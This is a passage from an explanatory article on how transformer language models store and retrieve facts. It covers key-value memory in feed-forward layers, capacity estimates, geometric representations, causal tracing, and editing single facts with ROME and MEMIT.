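W = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + …

Multiplying W by a query q returns each value in proportion to how well its key matches the query:

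Wq = (k₁ · q) v₁ + (k₂ · q) v₂ + …

Suppose Merkel's key is (1, 0), with a value that stands for "German", and Macron's key is (0, 1), with a value for "French". The dot product of the two keys is zero, so a query with Merkel's key returns exactly "German". If we add Giorgia Meloni, with the key (0.6, 0.8) and a value for "Italian", her key overlaps with both of the others, so each query returns a mixture of values.

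| Query | German | French | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merkel (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Macron (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Meloni (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |

Merkel's key returns her own value plus 0.6 of Meloni's, an effect called interference. The right answer still has the highest score in every row, so the memory works, but with less room for error. It fails if we add one more Italian speaker, Sergio Mattarella, with the key (0.8, −0.6). A query for Merkel then gives "Italian" a score of 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4 and "German" only 1.

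A feed-forward layer can avoid this mistake because it has a nonlinear step between its two matrices. In *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (2024), Nichani, Lee and Bietti construct a layer that approximately raises every match to a power before adding up the values. This shrinks partial matches but leaves a perfect match of 1 unchanged. With a power of three, the score for "Italian" is 0.6³ + 0.8³ = 0.73, so "German" has the highest score again.

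Another remedy is to use more dimensions. A plane has room for only two keys at right angles. A space with d dimensions has room for d, and for vastly more that are nearly at right angles. Two random vectors of length 1 typically have a dot product of about 1/√d in size, or 0.03 if d is 1,000. If the answer vectors are also random, each unrelated fact changes the score of a wrong answer by about 0.03 × 0.03 = 0.001, in a random direction. The changes from 10,000 facts mostly cancel and leave about √10,000 × 0.001 = 0.1, compared with a score of 1 for the right answer. A matrix with 1,000 rows and columns can therefore hold 10,000 facts comfortably, ten times as many as with keys exactly at right angles.

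Nichani and colleagues prove more generally that, with random keys and answers, the number of facts such a matrix can hold grows in proportion to its d² weights, apart from logarithmic factors. Their proof for a single matrix assumes that no two keys share an answer, and the Mattarella example shows why this matters. For a feed-forward layer with m neurons, the number of facts grows in proportion to m × d, again apart from logarithmic factors. The model in Geva's study had 4,096 neurons per layer and 1,024 dimensions. If we ignore the constants and logarithms, that is about four million facts per layer, or a thousand per neuron. On this theory, a neuron is unlikely to have a single readable meaning.

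Training also produces weights of this form. Each step of gradient descent adds the outer product of an error and an input to the weights, as the output matrix example showed. *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* concludes that any linear layer trained by gradient descent works as a key-value memory of its training examples, with past inputs as the keys. This is the best argument for the theory, although it applies equally to attention matrices.

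Nichani and colleagues did most of their analysis with random embeddings that stay fixed during training, and their results on learning concern a simplified attention layer. *Learning to Recall with Transformers Beyond Orthogonal Embeddings* (2026) analyses how gradient descent trains a one-layer transformer with both attention and a feed-forward layer. For short texts, the trained model's capacity grows at the best possible rate. Nobody has proved a comparable result for real models, which have many layers.

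### How much a model can store

Experiments on capacity measure knowledge in bits. Picking one birthplace out of 200 equally likely cities takes 7.6 bits, because 2 to the power of 7.6 is about 200. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on biographies of up to 20 million invented people, so the researchers knew exactly how much information the texts contained. Each person's randomly chosen birth date, birth city, university, subject of study, employer and gender together amount to 47.6 bits. The researchers used each model's remaining prediction error on names and attributes to calculate how many bits it had learned.

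After training on each fact 1,000 times, the models stored about 2 bits of information per weight, regardless of their depth or width. After training on each fact 100 times, they stored about 1 bit per weight. Reducing the precision of each weight from 16 bits to 8 after training made almost no difference, so the models that stored 2 bits per weight used about a quarter of the theoretical maximum of 8.

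A model with 7 billion parameters would hold 14 billion bits. Each attribute of an invented person takes 47.6 / 6 = 7.9 bits on average, so the model would hold about 1.8 billion such facts. Capacity depends heavily on the training text, though. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed the biographies with seven times as much useless text, capacity at 100 encounters per fact fell to a twentieth. When they put a special token at the start of every useful text, much as a web address might mark a page from Wikipedia, capacity recovered to half of what it was without the useless text.

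| Training | Bits per parameter | Facts in a 7-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 encounters per fact | 2 | 1.8 billion |
| 100 encounters | 1 | 880 million |
| 100 encounters, with useless text | 0.05 | 44 million |
| 100 encounters, with useless text and markers | 0.5 | 440 million |

These are extrapolations, since the largest models in the experiments had about half a billion parameters. Estimates for real facts also differ widely. Allen-Zhu and Li think 14 billion bits is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined. But *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites other researchers' estimate that memorising all of Wikidata, a public database of facts, would require about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data.

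Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, found a higher figure, about 3.6 bits per parameter, for GPT-type models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. They trained models on random sequences, which have no patterns to learn, so the models could only memorise them. At this rate, a model with 7 billion parameters could memorise about 25 billion bits, or 3 gigabytes, of random data. This figure and the earlier 2 bits measure different things, although *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* presents 3.6 as a refinement of 2. The earlier figure measures facts that models learned from sentences and could later use to answer questions. Because 3.6 measures raw data, dividing it by 7.9 bits would overstate the number of usable facts.

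These measurements show capacity growing in proportion to the number of weights, as the theory of associative memory predicts. However, this doesn't distinguish the key-value view from other efficient ways of storing facts. Any of them would show the same growth, because each weight holds a fixed number of bits, so the maximum amount of information a model can store is proportional to its number of weights.

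The measurements are also for the whole model, not the feed-forward layers specifically. When Allen-Zhu and Li removed these layers completely, models still stored about 2 bits per parameter after training on each fact 1,000 times. Nichani and colleagues prove that a transformer can store its facts in the attention matrices alone. *The AI Hippocampus* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of memory in language models, lists storage in attention as a rival hypothesis. The feed-forward layers do seem to help with rarer facts, since removing them cut the capacity per parameter by a factor of more than 1.5 when models were trained on each fact only 100 times.

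### Layers built to store facts

If feed-forward layers are key-value memories, it should be possible to write facts into them directly, without training. Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers*, do this by calculating the weights. They count a fact as stored if the layer's output for a key has a higher dot product with the correct value than with any other value. The number of weights any method needs to store N facts with M possible answers grows at least in proportion to N × log M.

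The output only has to point closer to the correct value than to the others, so the layer doesn't need to reproduce the value exactly. The construction takes advantage of this in two steps:

1. An encoder, which contains the neurons, converts each key into a short code for its answer.
2. A linear decoder expands the code into a vector in the residual stream, where the correct answer has the highest score.

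The codes can be short because many nearly perpendicular vectors fit into few dimensions. In experiments, these layers needed 5 to 150 times fewer weights than the construction by Nichani and colleagues, which has large logarithmic factors. The number of weights grew with the number of facts at the same rate as in layers trained by gradient descent. For both built and trained layers, Dugan and colleagues could predict the size needed from how easy the answer vectors are to tell apart.

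They then placed their layers in small transformers and trained the rest of the network to use them. In a one-layer transformer, they could replace the whole feed-forward layer with one that held different facts. The model then gave the new answers accurately, and its loss on other tokens rose by only about 3 per cent. They also found that layers that store more facts per weight are harder for the rest of the transformer to use.

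This is good evidence that a feed-forward layer can work as a dictionary at close to the best possible efficiency. It is weaker evidence that trained models do so, because two layers can need the same number of weights and still use different methods. The built layers also start from a given list of keys and answers, whereas in a trained language model the earlier layers produce the keys and learn at the same time as the layer that uses them.

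### Models with a lookup table

Some recent designs add an explicit memory to the transformer. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes one called Engram, developed at Peking University and DeepSeek. At each position, Engram uses a fixed formula, called a hash, to convert each of two short sequences, the last two tokens and the last three, into row numbers in large tables of learned vectors, so it always fetches the same rows for "Angela Merkel".

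Different phrases can map to the same row, and a phrase can have several meanings. Engram therefore compares the retrieved vector with the residual stream and multiplies the vector by a number between 0 and 1. If the two don't match, this number is close to 0 and the memory has little effect. Otherwise the retrieved information enters the residual stream, and the usual layers process it.

Cheng and colleagues compared two models with 26.7 billion parameters each, trained on the same 262 billion tokens with the same amount of computation per token. One divided its feed-forward layers into 72 selectable experts. The other had 55 experts and used the saved parameters for a 5.7-billion-parameter memory. The model with memory scored higher on nearly all tests, with its largest gains outside factual recall. It scored 55.9 against the other model's 50.9 on BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning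 tasks. The differences were smaller on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions (50.7 against 48.8), and on PopQA, which includes many obscure subjects (19.4 against 19.2).

Their explanation is that ordinary transformers spend several early layers recognising names and set phrases. In one example they cite, a model needed about six layers to recognise "Diana, Princess of Wales" as a particular person. A table does much of this in one step, which leaves more layers for other work. In support, they found that the vectors at layer 5 of the model with memory most resembled those at about layer 12 of the model without it.

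When the researchers switched the memory off after training, the model kept 29 to 44 per cent of its scores on factual tests, but 81 to 93 per cent on reading comprehension, where the text supplies the answer. They conclude that the memory is the main store of factual knowledge. They also warn that part of the loss may come from the disruption, because the model never ran without the memory during training.

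Even if the conclusion is right, it applies to a model that had a table throughout training. An ordinary transformer has no such table and may store the same facts differently. The case for the memory assumes that ordinary transformers lack a lookup operation and have to imitate one through computation. If their feed-forward layers already worked as efficient dictionaries, adding another should help less. The comparison also showed that a table can't replace the rest of the network. In smaller models, performance was best when the memory had 20 to 25 per cent of the parameters that are inactive for any one token, and fell as that share grew much larger.

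Engram's keys also differ from the keys in the theory. They consist of two or three neighbouring tokens, so the table can hold a vector for "Angela Merkel" but usually not for the combination of her name with "mother tongue". Later layers still have to select the language from that vector. This resembles a rival account in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026), in which the learned vector for a subject already contains its attributes and the feed-forward layer only selects the one needed to answer the question.

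## The view that knowledge lies in the geometry of learned vectors

On the geometric view, the vectors themselves carry knowledge. Training gives related things similar vectors, so much of what a model has learned lies in how the vectors are arranged. Merkel's vector would resemble Macron's in the directions that stand for politics, and the footballer Thomas Müller's in the directions that stand for speaking German. In an associative memory, by contrast, the facts about Merkel are in the matrix and her vector is only used to look them up, so almost any vector will do if it differs enough from the others.

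The idea is older than the transformer. Word2vec and GloVe, two methods from the early 2010s, gave each word a vector using only the words that occur near it, but some directions among these vectors matched concepts (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024, *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*). Suppose "cow" is at (3, 1), "calf" at (3, 3), "cat" at (1, 1) and "kitten" at (1, 3). Subtracting "cow" from "calf" gives (0, 2), and adding that to "cat" gives "kitten". The direction (0, 2) means "young" for both animals.

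### Concepts as directions

The linear representation hypothesis applies this idea to the activations of language models. Engels and colleagues split it into two claims:

1. Each feature, meaning a property that the model represents, lies along a single line in the space of activations.
2. An activation vector is a sum of the few features that apply to the text.

x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + …

Here v is the direction of a feature and f is its strength, which is zero for most features. The directions may overlap slightly, so there can be more directions than dimensions.

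Park and colleagues gave the hypothesis a more exact form in 2023. According to *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theories about language models, they defined it for both the vectors that go into the final prediction and the output vectors of the tokens. For the output vectors, it means that pairs of words which differ in one concept, such as "king" and "queen", all differ in the same direction. For the last vector before the prediction, it means that moving along a concept's direction changes the probability of that concept and no other. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) writes the second half of that condition as:

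P(z | ℓ + αℓₘ) = P(z | ℓ)

Here ℓ is the last vector, ℓₘ is the direction for concept m, α is the distance moved, and z is any concept that can vary independently of m. If m is "French rather than English" and z is "female rather than male", adding ℓₘ may turn "king" into "roi" but must not make "queen" or "reine" more likely.

It is harder to say when two such directions are at right angles. If we double the first number in every last vector and halve it in every output vector, all dot products stay the same, and so do all predictions. But the angles change: (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, while (2, 1) and (2, −1) are not. Park and colleagues therefore introduced a "causal inner product", which measures angles after a change of coordinates. With λ for the last vector, γ for a token's output vector, γ₀ for a constant vector and A for an invertible matrix, the new coordinates are:

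ℓ = A⁻ᵀλ and g = A(γ − γ₀)

Their dot product is λ · γ − λ · γ₀. The second term is the same for every token, so softmax gives the same probabilities as before. In these coordinates, the same geometry describes both reading a concept with a probe and changing it by adding a vector.

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the linear representation hypothesis is a family of hypotheses, which differ in the representations they count as the same. For example, a claim about right angles has no fixed meaning if the stretched and unstretched versions above count as one representation.

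### Circles and other curves

Days of the week don't fit on a line very well. If Monday is at one end and Sunday at the other, two neighbouring days are as far apart as possible. A circle solves this by giving day number a, counted from 0 to 6, the position:

(cos(2πa/7), sin(2πa/7))

Engels and colleagues found such circles in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They used existing sparse autoencoders for GPT-2 and trained their own for Mistral 7B, then grouped the autoencoders' directions by similarity and examined each group. The days of the week and the months each lay in order around a circle in both models, as did the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2.

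Needing two numbers to describe a point on a circle doesn't by itself refute the first claim, because the plane might contain two separate features. Engels and colleagues call a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift splits it into two features that are statistically independent or that never occur together. Latitude and longitude could fail this test because they are independent, and dog breeds because a dog is normally described as one breed at a time. Real activations never satisfy the definition exactly, so the researchers measured how close each group came. The circles scored among the highest of 1,000 groups in GPT-2.

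The researchers then tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 questions correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. On similar questions about months, they scored 125 and 143 out of 144. In early layers, moving the first day to another day's position on the circle and replacing the rest of the vector with its average changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole vector. GPT-2 also has the circle but answered only 8 of the 49 questions correctly, so having the circle doesn't guarantee that a model can calculate with it.

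These results change the first claim of the hypothesis and leave the second one standing. The vector is still a sum of features, but a feature can now have several dimensions:

x = V₁f₁ + V₂f₂ + …

Each f is a short list of numbers instead of a single number, and each V is a matrix that places the list in its own small region of the space. It is unclear how often models need such features. Engels and colleagues found few others that they could interpret, and they couldn't tell whether the models have few of them or their method missed them.

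A circle also suggests that the points between Monday and Tuesday have meanings, such as "late on Monday". Engels and colleagues found that "very late on Monday" shifts the vector slightly towards Tuesday. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this more closely, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B. When they moved the vector around the circle at a constant speed in an early layer, the model's output barely changed near each of the seven days and changed quickly in between. Stating the time of day shifted the vector by at most 6.3 degrees, about as much as irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" did. Neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart.

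The researchers also used prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the vector for "Wednesday" along the circle had almost no effect on the predicted hour, while moving it in a direction outside the circle changed the prediction by one or two hours. In ordinary web text, the vectors fell into seven clusters with little between them. The order of the days is therefore in the geometry, but the researchers seem to have added the curve that connects them.

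Numbers may be a better case for a continuous curve than weekdays, because there are numbers between 7 and 8 but no day between Monday and Tuesday. The weekday results therefore don't settle whether models use the points between values. Gupta and colleagues mention that researchers have also reported helical representations of numbers. A helix combines a line with a circle. If one turn covers ten numbers, then 7, 17 and 27 share an angle, which gives their last digit, while their positions along the axis give their size.

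### Reading a relation with one matrix

A fact also needs a relation. If "German" is part of Merkel's vector, one fixed operation might extract the mother tongue from anyone's vector. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, tested this with 47 relations, such as the instrument a musician plays or the colour of a fruit. For each relation, they approximated everything that happens between the subject's vector s and the last vector with one matrix and one added vector:

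o ≈ βWs + b

To find W, they measured how small changes in s change the last vector, and averaged the results over eight examples. If the computation is linear, these measurements are the same for every subject, so a matrix based on eight musicians should work for the rest. W tends to underestimate the size of the change, and the number β corrects for this.

Hernandez and colleagues included only facts the model got right. For 48 per cent of the relations, the matrix gave the same answer as the model for more than half of the subjects. The worst results were for relations whose answers are the names of people or companies. GPT-J correctly named the chief executives of 69 companies, but no linear method reproduced more than 6 per cent of its answers. They suggest there may be too many possible names for a single layer to encode linearly.

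The matrix also works in reverse, which is evidence that the model uses this structure. To make the model answer "guitar" instead of "trumpet" for Miles Davis, the researchers calculated the change in his vector that would turn one answer into the other:

Δs = W⁻¹(o_guitar − o_trumpet)

For many relations, adding Δs changed the answer about as reliably as replacing Davis's vector with that of a guitarist.

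The vector can contain the right answer even when the model gives a wrong one. Hernandez and colleagues wrote prompts that state a falsehood twice, such as "The capital city of England is Oslo", and then begin the sentence again for GPT-J to complete. GPT-J ranked the true answer first in 2 per cent of cases. When the researchers applied the matrix for the relation to the vector at "England", the true answer came first in 54 per cent.

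All of this evidence concerns activations, however, and doesn't show how the weights store the facts. When Hernandez and colleagues applied the same method to the subject's embedding, before any layer had processed it, its predictions matched the model's answers much less often. The early layers must therefore add most of the attributes, and they could do so with key-value pairs. In the stronger form of the geometric view, the arrangement of vectors is the memory itself, which would require the facts to be in vectors learned during training.

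### Separate links that form a map

In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) looked for this kind of memory in small models trained from scratch. The facts the models had to learn were the links in a graph, which is a set of nodes with some pairs connected. In most experiments, many separate paths of equal length ran outwards from one central node. In a training example, the model was given one node and had to predict a neighbour.

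The two kinds of memory calculate the score for node v after node u differently:

lookup: score = Φ(u)ᵀ W Φ(v)

geometry: score = Φ(u) · Φ(v)

Φ(u) is the embedding of node u. The lookup is an associative memory that stores the links in the matrix W. The geometric version has no such matrix, so the embeddings have to store the links. Suppose each path has three nodes, and training has given them vectors of length 1. In order from the centre, the vectors for path A are at 0, 15 and 30 degrees, and those for path B are at −90, −105 and −120 degrees.

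| Pair of nodes | Linked in training? | Lookup score | Geometric score |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of A, middle of A | yes | 1 | 0.97 |
| End of A, start of A | no | 0 | 0.87 |
| End of A, start of B | no | 0 | −0.50 |

The lookup treats both unlinked pairs alike. The geometric scores show which pair lies on a single path, although no training example contained this information.

The researchers tested for this difference by giving a model the node at the end of a path and asking for the node at its start. To answer by lookup, the model has to step back through the path one link at a time, and a chain of up to ten such steps is very hard to learn from the final answer alone. But after training on all the links and on the answers for three quarters of the paths, transformers answered for the remaining paths with up to 100 per cent accuracy, in graphs of up to 50,000 nodes. Models whose embeddings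 stayed at their random starting values failed. In the successful models, the two ends of a path had similar embeddings.

Noroozizadeh and colleagues found the same arrangement when they trained models only on single links, with no questions about whole paths. It is unclear why the models learned this arrangement, since a lookup would have worked equally well. The researchers tested four possible explanations and found evidence against each.

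| Possible explanation | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| Questions about whole paths force the model to build a map | The map also forms without them |
| The model can't store the links as a lookup | It does so on small graphs if its embeddings are kept fixed |
| Training finds a lookup less easily | On a small graph, the lookup took 2 training steps and the map about 100 |
| A map takes up less space | For graphs with few links per node, a lookup needs at most twice as much |

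A partial answer comes from a simpler model, which has only an embedding table and no layers. A graph can be written as a matrix with a 1 for each linked pair. The fifth power of this matrix gives the number of five-step routes between any two nodes. Certain patterns across the nodes, called eigenvectors, only change in size when multiplied by the matrix. A pattern that doubles with each multiplication is 32 times as large after five, while one with a factor of 1 hasn't grown. The patterns with the largest factors therefore describe the overall shape of the graph. In the simple model, gradient descent kept mainly these patterns, even though the embeddings had room for all of them.

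This explains how a map can come from single links, but not why a transformer would learn a map instead of an ordinary lookup, because the simple model can't store a lookup. The transformers' maps were also less tidy, which the researchers attribute to some remaining lookup memory. They think the lookup view is enough for unconnected facts and that geometry matters when facts depend on one another. Merkel's mother tongue is closer to an unconnected fact, and nobody can work it out from the overall shape of a graph.

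### Storing a subject's attributes in its vector

Ravfogel and colleagues show that geometric storage also works for unconnected facts. They consider N subjects and R relations, and match subjects with attributes at random, so that no fact helps to predict another. They prove that a transformer with one layer can recall all N × R facts if its vectors have this many dimensions:

d = 6R log₂N + 1

For N subjects and R relations, each attribute has a code of 6 log₂N entries, each +1 or −1. A subject's vector consists of the codes for its R attributes, placed end to end, followed by one entry reserved for the relation. With 4,096 subjects and 8 relations, log₂N is 12, so each code has 72 entries and the vector has 577. Codes of this length are different enough to tell apart because the dot product of a code with itself is 72, and with any other code it is at most 54.

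The model answers a question in three steps:

1. Attention adds the subject's vector and the relation's vector, so that one position holds all the attributes and the number of the relation.
2. The feed-forward layer turns this number into a gate g for each block of the vector, which is 1 for the relation in the question and 0 for the others.
3. The layer passes on the block whose gate is 1 and blocks the rest.

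The last step needs only the function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. In a simplified version with codes of 0s and 1s, each entry x goes through:

ReLU(x + 10g − 10)

If g is 1, the two tens cancel and x passes through unchanged. If g is 0, the sum is negative and the result is zero. Suppose the question is about Merkel's mother tongue, the code for "German" is (1, 0), and the code for "Hamburg", her birthplace, is (1, 1).

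| Entry in Merkel's vector | x | g | x + 10g − 10 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother tongue, first | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mother tongue, second | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Birthplace, first | 1 | 0 | −9 | 0 |
| Birthplace, second | 1 | 0 | −9 | 0 |

Adding the two blocks gives (1, 0), the code for "German". In the proof, the codes also contain −1, so a second ReLU for each entry lets negative values through. The selector uses the same few weights for every subject.

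The selector is small because the facts are stored in the embedding table, which has one row of 577 numbers for each of the 4,096 subjects, or about 2.4 million numbers in total. Storing the 32,768 facts at 12 bits each requires at least 393,216 bits. Each number in the table is +1 or −1 and counts as one bit, so the table uses about six times the minimum. This arrangement saves computation because the model looks up only one row of the table for each token, whereas an ordinary feed-forward layer uses all its weights.

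Each relation also adds dimensions to the vectors, about 120 for a million subjects, so 16 relations need about 1,900 dimensions and 300 relations need about 36,000. But trained models need fewer dimensions than the proof uses. In experiments with 4,096 subjects and 16 relations, 128 dimensions were enough for perfect recall, compared with 1,153 in the proof. When Ravfogel and colleagues fixed the subjects' embeddings at random values, the model needed 512 dimensions.

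In their most direct test, they froze the feed-forward layer after training, randomly reassigned attributes to subjects, and calculated new subject vectors that encoded the new pairings. The frozen layer gave correct answers to a substantial share of questions about these facts, which it had never processed. A layer that stored the old facts would have done no better than chance, as happened in models trained with random, fixed embeddings. In the experiment by Dugan and colleagues, replacing the feed-forward layer replaced the facts. Transformers can evidently store facts in either the embeddings or the feed-forward layer, depending on what training is allowed to change.

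The errors of models with too few dimensions support the same conclusion. In models with 24 to 48 dimensions for 16 relations, 78 to 84 per cent of wrong answers were correct attributes of the right subject but for a different relation, as if a model asked for Merkel's mother tongue had answered "Hamburg". The share expected by chance is 0.37 per cent. In a model with fixed embeddings and accuracy similar to the best of these, it was 39 per cent.

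### How much of this holds for pretrained models

For pretrained language models, the evidence comes only from probes. Ravfogel and colleagues trained linear probes on five models with 0.5 to 14 billion weights to predict the answer's output vector from the subject's vector. At the best layer, the probes ranked the correct token first in the whole vocabulary in 58 to 66 per cent of cases for people they had not been trained on, and in 33 to 46 per cent of cases for films. On a separate set of Wikipedia facts that the models could recall, the probes did so in 53 to 55 per cent of cases, compared with 14 to 18 per cent for always giving the most common answer.

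These results show that many attributes are present in linear form, which extends the findings of Hernandez and colleagues to newer models. Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that the results don't show that the models use a selector. The probes also worked noticeably better on later layers than on the embeddings, whereas in the proof the embedding contains everything from the start.

Part of the reason may be that most names are split into several tokens, so no single embedding belongs to one person. Ravfogel and colleagues trained a small model on about 184,000 sentences about real people, companies and other subjects, and could read 71 per cent of the answers from its embeddings. In a similar experiment in which every name was a single token, the figure was above 97 per cent.

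In a large model, the attributes that the early layers add to a name must come from those layers' own weights. The two views could therefore both be right, but about different stages of recall. Key-value pairs in the early layers would add attributes to Merkel's vector, and later layers would select from them. The facts would then still be stored in the feed-forward weights, and the geometry would be the form in which the rest of the network receives them.

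## Can a fact be found and changed in one place?

If the feed-forward layers store Merkel's mother tongue as a key-value pair, researchers should be able to find that pair and overwrite it. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues searched for facts with causal tracing, a form of activation patching, and then changed them by editing a single weight matrix. The edits worked, but later studies weakened the link between finding a fact and changing it by showing that an edit can succeed in a layer where tracing finds little sign of the fact.

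### Causal tracing

Causal tracing compares three runs of a model:

1. The model processes "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", and the researchers save its activations.
2. The model processes the same prompt, but the researchers add random noise to the embeddings of the name. This hides whom the prompt is about, so "German" becomes much less probable.
3. The researchers repeat the noisy run and restore one activation to its saved value, such as the vector at "Merkel" after layer 15.

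The effect of an activation is the probability that it recovers:

effect = P(German, with noise and one activation restored) − P(German, with noise)

Meng and colleagues did this for 1,000 facts that GPT-2 got right. The noise lowered the average probability of the correct answer from 27 to 8.5 per cent. Restoring the vector at the last token of the name recovered up to 8.7 percentage points, at layer 15 of 48. Restoring the output of a single feed-forward or attention layer did almost nothing, so they restored about ten neighbouring layers at a time. At the last token of the name, feed-forward outputs then recovered up to 6.6 points and attention outputs only 1.6. There are exceptions, such as the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric, for which the decisive vectors were at "Mitsubishi" rather than "Electric".

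To test what the feed-forward layers contribute, the researchers restored a vector at the name but held the feed-forward outputs at that position to their noisy values. Vectors from the lowest layers then lost their effect, while vectors from higher layers kept most of theirs. The feed-forward layers in between therefore seem to retrieve the fact once the name is restored. Holding the attention outputs to their noisy values did not have the same effect.

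### Rewriting a fact with ROME

To test whether the weights of these layers hold the facts, Meng and colleagues developed Rank-One Model Editing, or ROME. It changes the second matrix of one feed-forward layer, which turns neuron activations into the layer's output. ROME treats this matrix as an associative memory, in which a key is the whole list of neuron activations. Changing Merkel's mother tongue to Danish takes two vectors:

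- The key k is the list of neuron activations at "Merkel", averaged over about 50 short texts that end with her name.
- The value v is a layer output that makes the model continue the prompt with "Danish". An optimisation procedure searches for it, with a penalty for changing how the model continues "Angela Merkel is a".

The new matrix W′ has to return v for k and disturb the other facts as little as possible. If the columns of K are the existing keys and the columns of V are their values, the problem is:

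minimise ‖W′K − V‖² subject to W′k = v

Suppose the old matrix W already fits the existing pairs as well as possible. Setting the derivative of its squared error to zero gives WKKᵀ = VKᵀ. For the new matrix, the constraint adds a term with an unknown vector Λ, so that W′KKᵀ = VKᵀ + Λkᵀ. Subtracting the first equation from the second and writing C for KKᵀ leaves (W′ − W)C = Λkᵀ. Multiplying by the inverse of C gives the edit:

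W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ

The condition W′k = v then determines Λ:

Λ = (v − Wk) / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

The numerator is the difference between the output we want and the current one, and the denominator is a single number. The added matrix is an outer product of two vectors, so it has rank one. Nobody has a list of a model's real keys, so Meng and colleagues estimated C from neuron activations on Wikipedia text.

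C matters because keys overlap. With the earlier keys for Merkel (1, 0), Macron (0, 1) and Meloni (0.6, 0.8), C has the rows (1.36, 0.48) and (0.48, 1.64). For Merkel's key k, C⁻¹k is (0.82, −0.24), and dividing it by kᵀC⁻¹k = 0.82 gives (1, −0.29). The dot product of this vector with a person's key is the share of the change that affects that person.

| Query | Share of the change with ROME | Share without C |
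|---|---|---|
| Merkel | 1 | 1 |
| Macron | −0.29 | 0 |
| Meloni | 0.37 | 0.6 |

ROME spreads the damage more evenly. The sum of the squared side effects falls from 0.36 to 0.22.

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, their collection of false statements to which a model initially assigns low probability. The table shows how often GPT-2 gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one after an edit, for the original prompt and for paraphrases. The last column shows how often the correct answer was still more probable than the new one for similar subjects.

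| Method | Original prompt | Paraphrases | Similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| ROME | 100% | 96.4% | 75.4% |
| Ordinary training on one layer | 100% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Editing knowledge neurons | 28.7% | 28.0% | 72.9% |

The edits also affected text that GPT-2 generated freely. After an edit that changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model wrote that he had invented the first vaccine, but it didn't describe the physicist Robert Millikan as a doctor. On average, edits worked best at the last token of the name and in the middle layers, where tracing had also found the largest effects. Meng and colleagues took this agreement as evidence that these layers store the facts.

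ROME inserts one fact at a time. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) introduced its successor, MEMIT, which spreads the change over several layers and can handle about 100 times as many edits as other methods. But *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) reports that as MEMIT made up to 2,000 edits one after another, GPT-J's answers about subjects similar to the edited ones got steadily worse. Interference in an associative memory would produce this kind of decline.

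### Edits succeed where tracing finds little

Tracing and editing agreed when results were averaged over many facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) checked individual facts in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, using 652 facts that GPT-J knew. ROME and MEMIT usually edit layers 4 to 9 of this model, but for many facts, tracing pointed to layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. If tracing shows where a model stores a fact, an edit should work best in that layer.

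The researchers edited each fact at nine different layers. They measured success as the share of the possible increase in the new answer's probability:

score = (P_after − P_before) / (1 − P_before)

ROME's average score was 99 per cent at layer 6 and above 96 per cent at every other layer tested except the last. The correlation between the tracing effect and edit success was −0.13 at layer 6 and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8 per cent.

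Scores this close to the maximum leave little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues found the same mismatch when they scored edits on paraphrases or similar subjects, and when they used GPT-2. They also tried other editing methods and other tasks, such as erasing or strengthening the true answer, where knowing the location should help. Tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2 per cent of the variation.

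Their suggested explanation is based on how layers' outputs add up in the residual stream. Suppose several layers together add 5 to the score of "German". An edit that makes one layer add 8 to "Danish" will make "Danish" score higher, even if that layer supplied none of the 5. The old fact may still be in the weights, but the edit overrides it. As Hase and colleagues put it, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." A successful edit therefore shows that a layer can hold a fact, but not that it held the original fact. Causal tracing, like other activation patching, can't identify the weights that held the original fact either.

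### What else changes after an edit

Changing one fact usually means that others must change too. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023), Cohen, Biran and colleagues tested whether edited models give the right answers about related facts. They counted only successful edits and used only questions for which the model knew the relevant facts before the edit. The examples below suppose that an edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. The figures are average accuracies for GPT-2 on four of their six tests.

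| What the model should do | Example | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draw a logical consequence | Carminowe's sibling is Prince | 26.5% | 29.0% |
| Combine the edit with a fact about the new answer | The profession of Prince's sibling | 37.9% | 35.3% |
| Apply the edit to an indirect description | The sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records | 37.7% | 39.1% |
| Keep other facts about the subject | Prince's mother | 37.6% | 39.1% |

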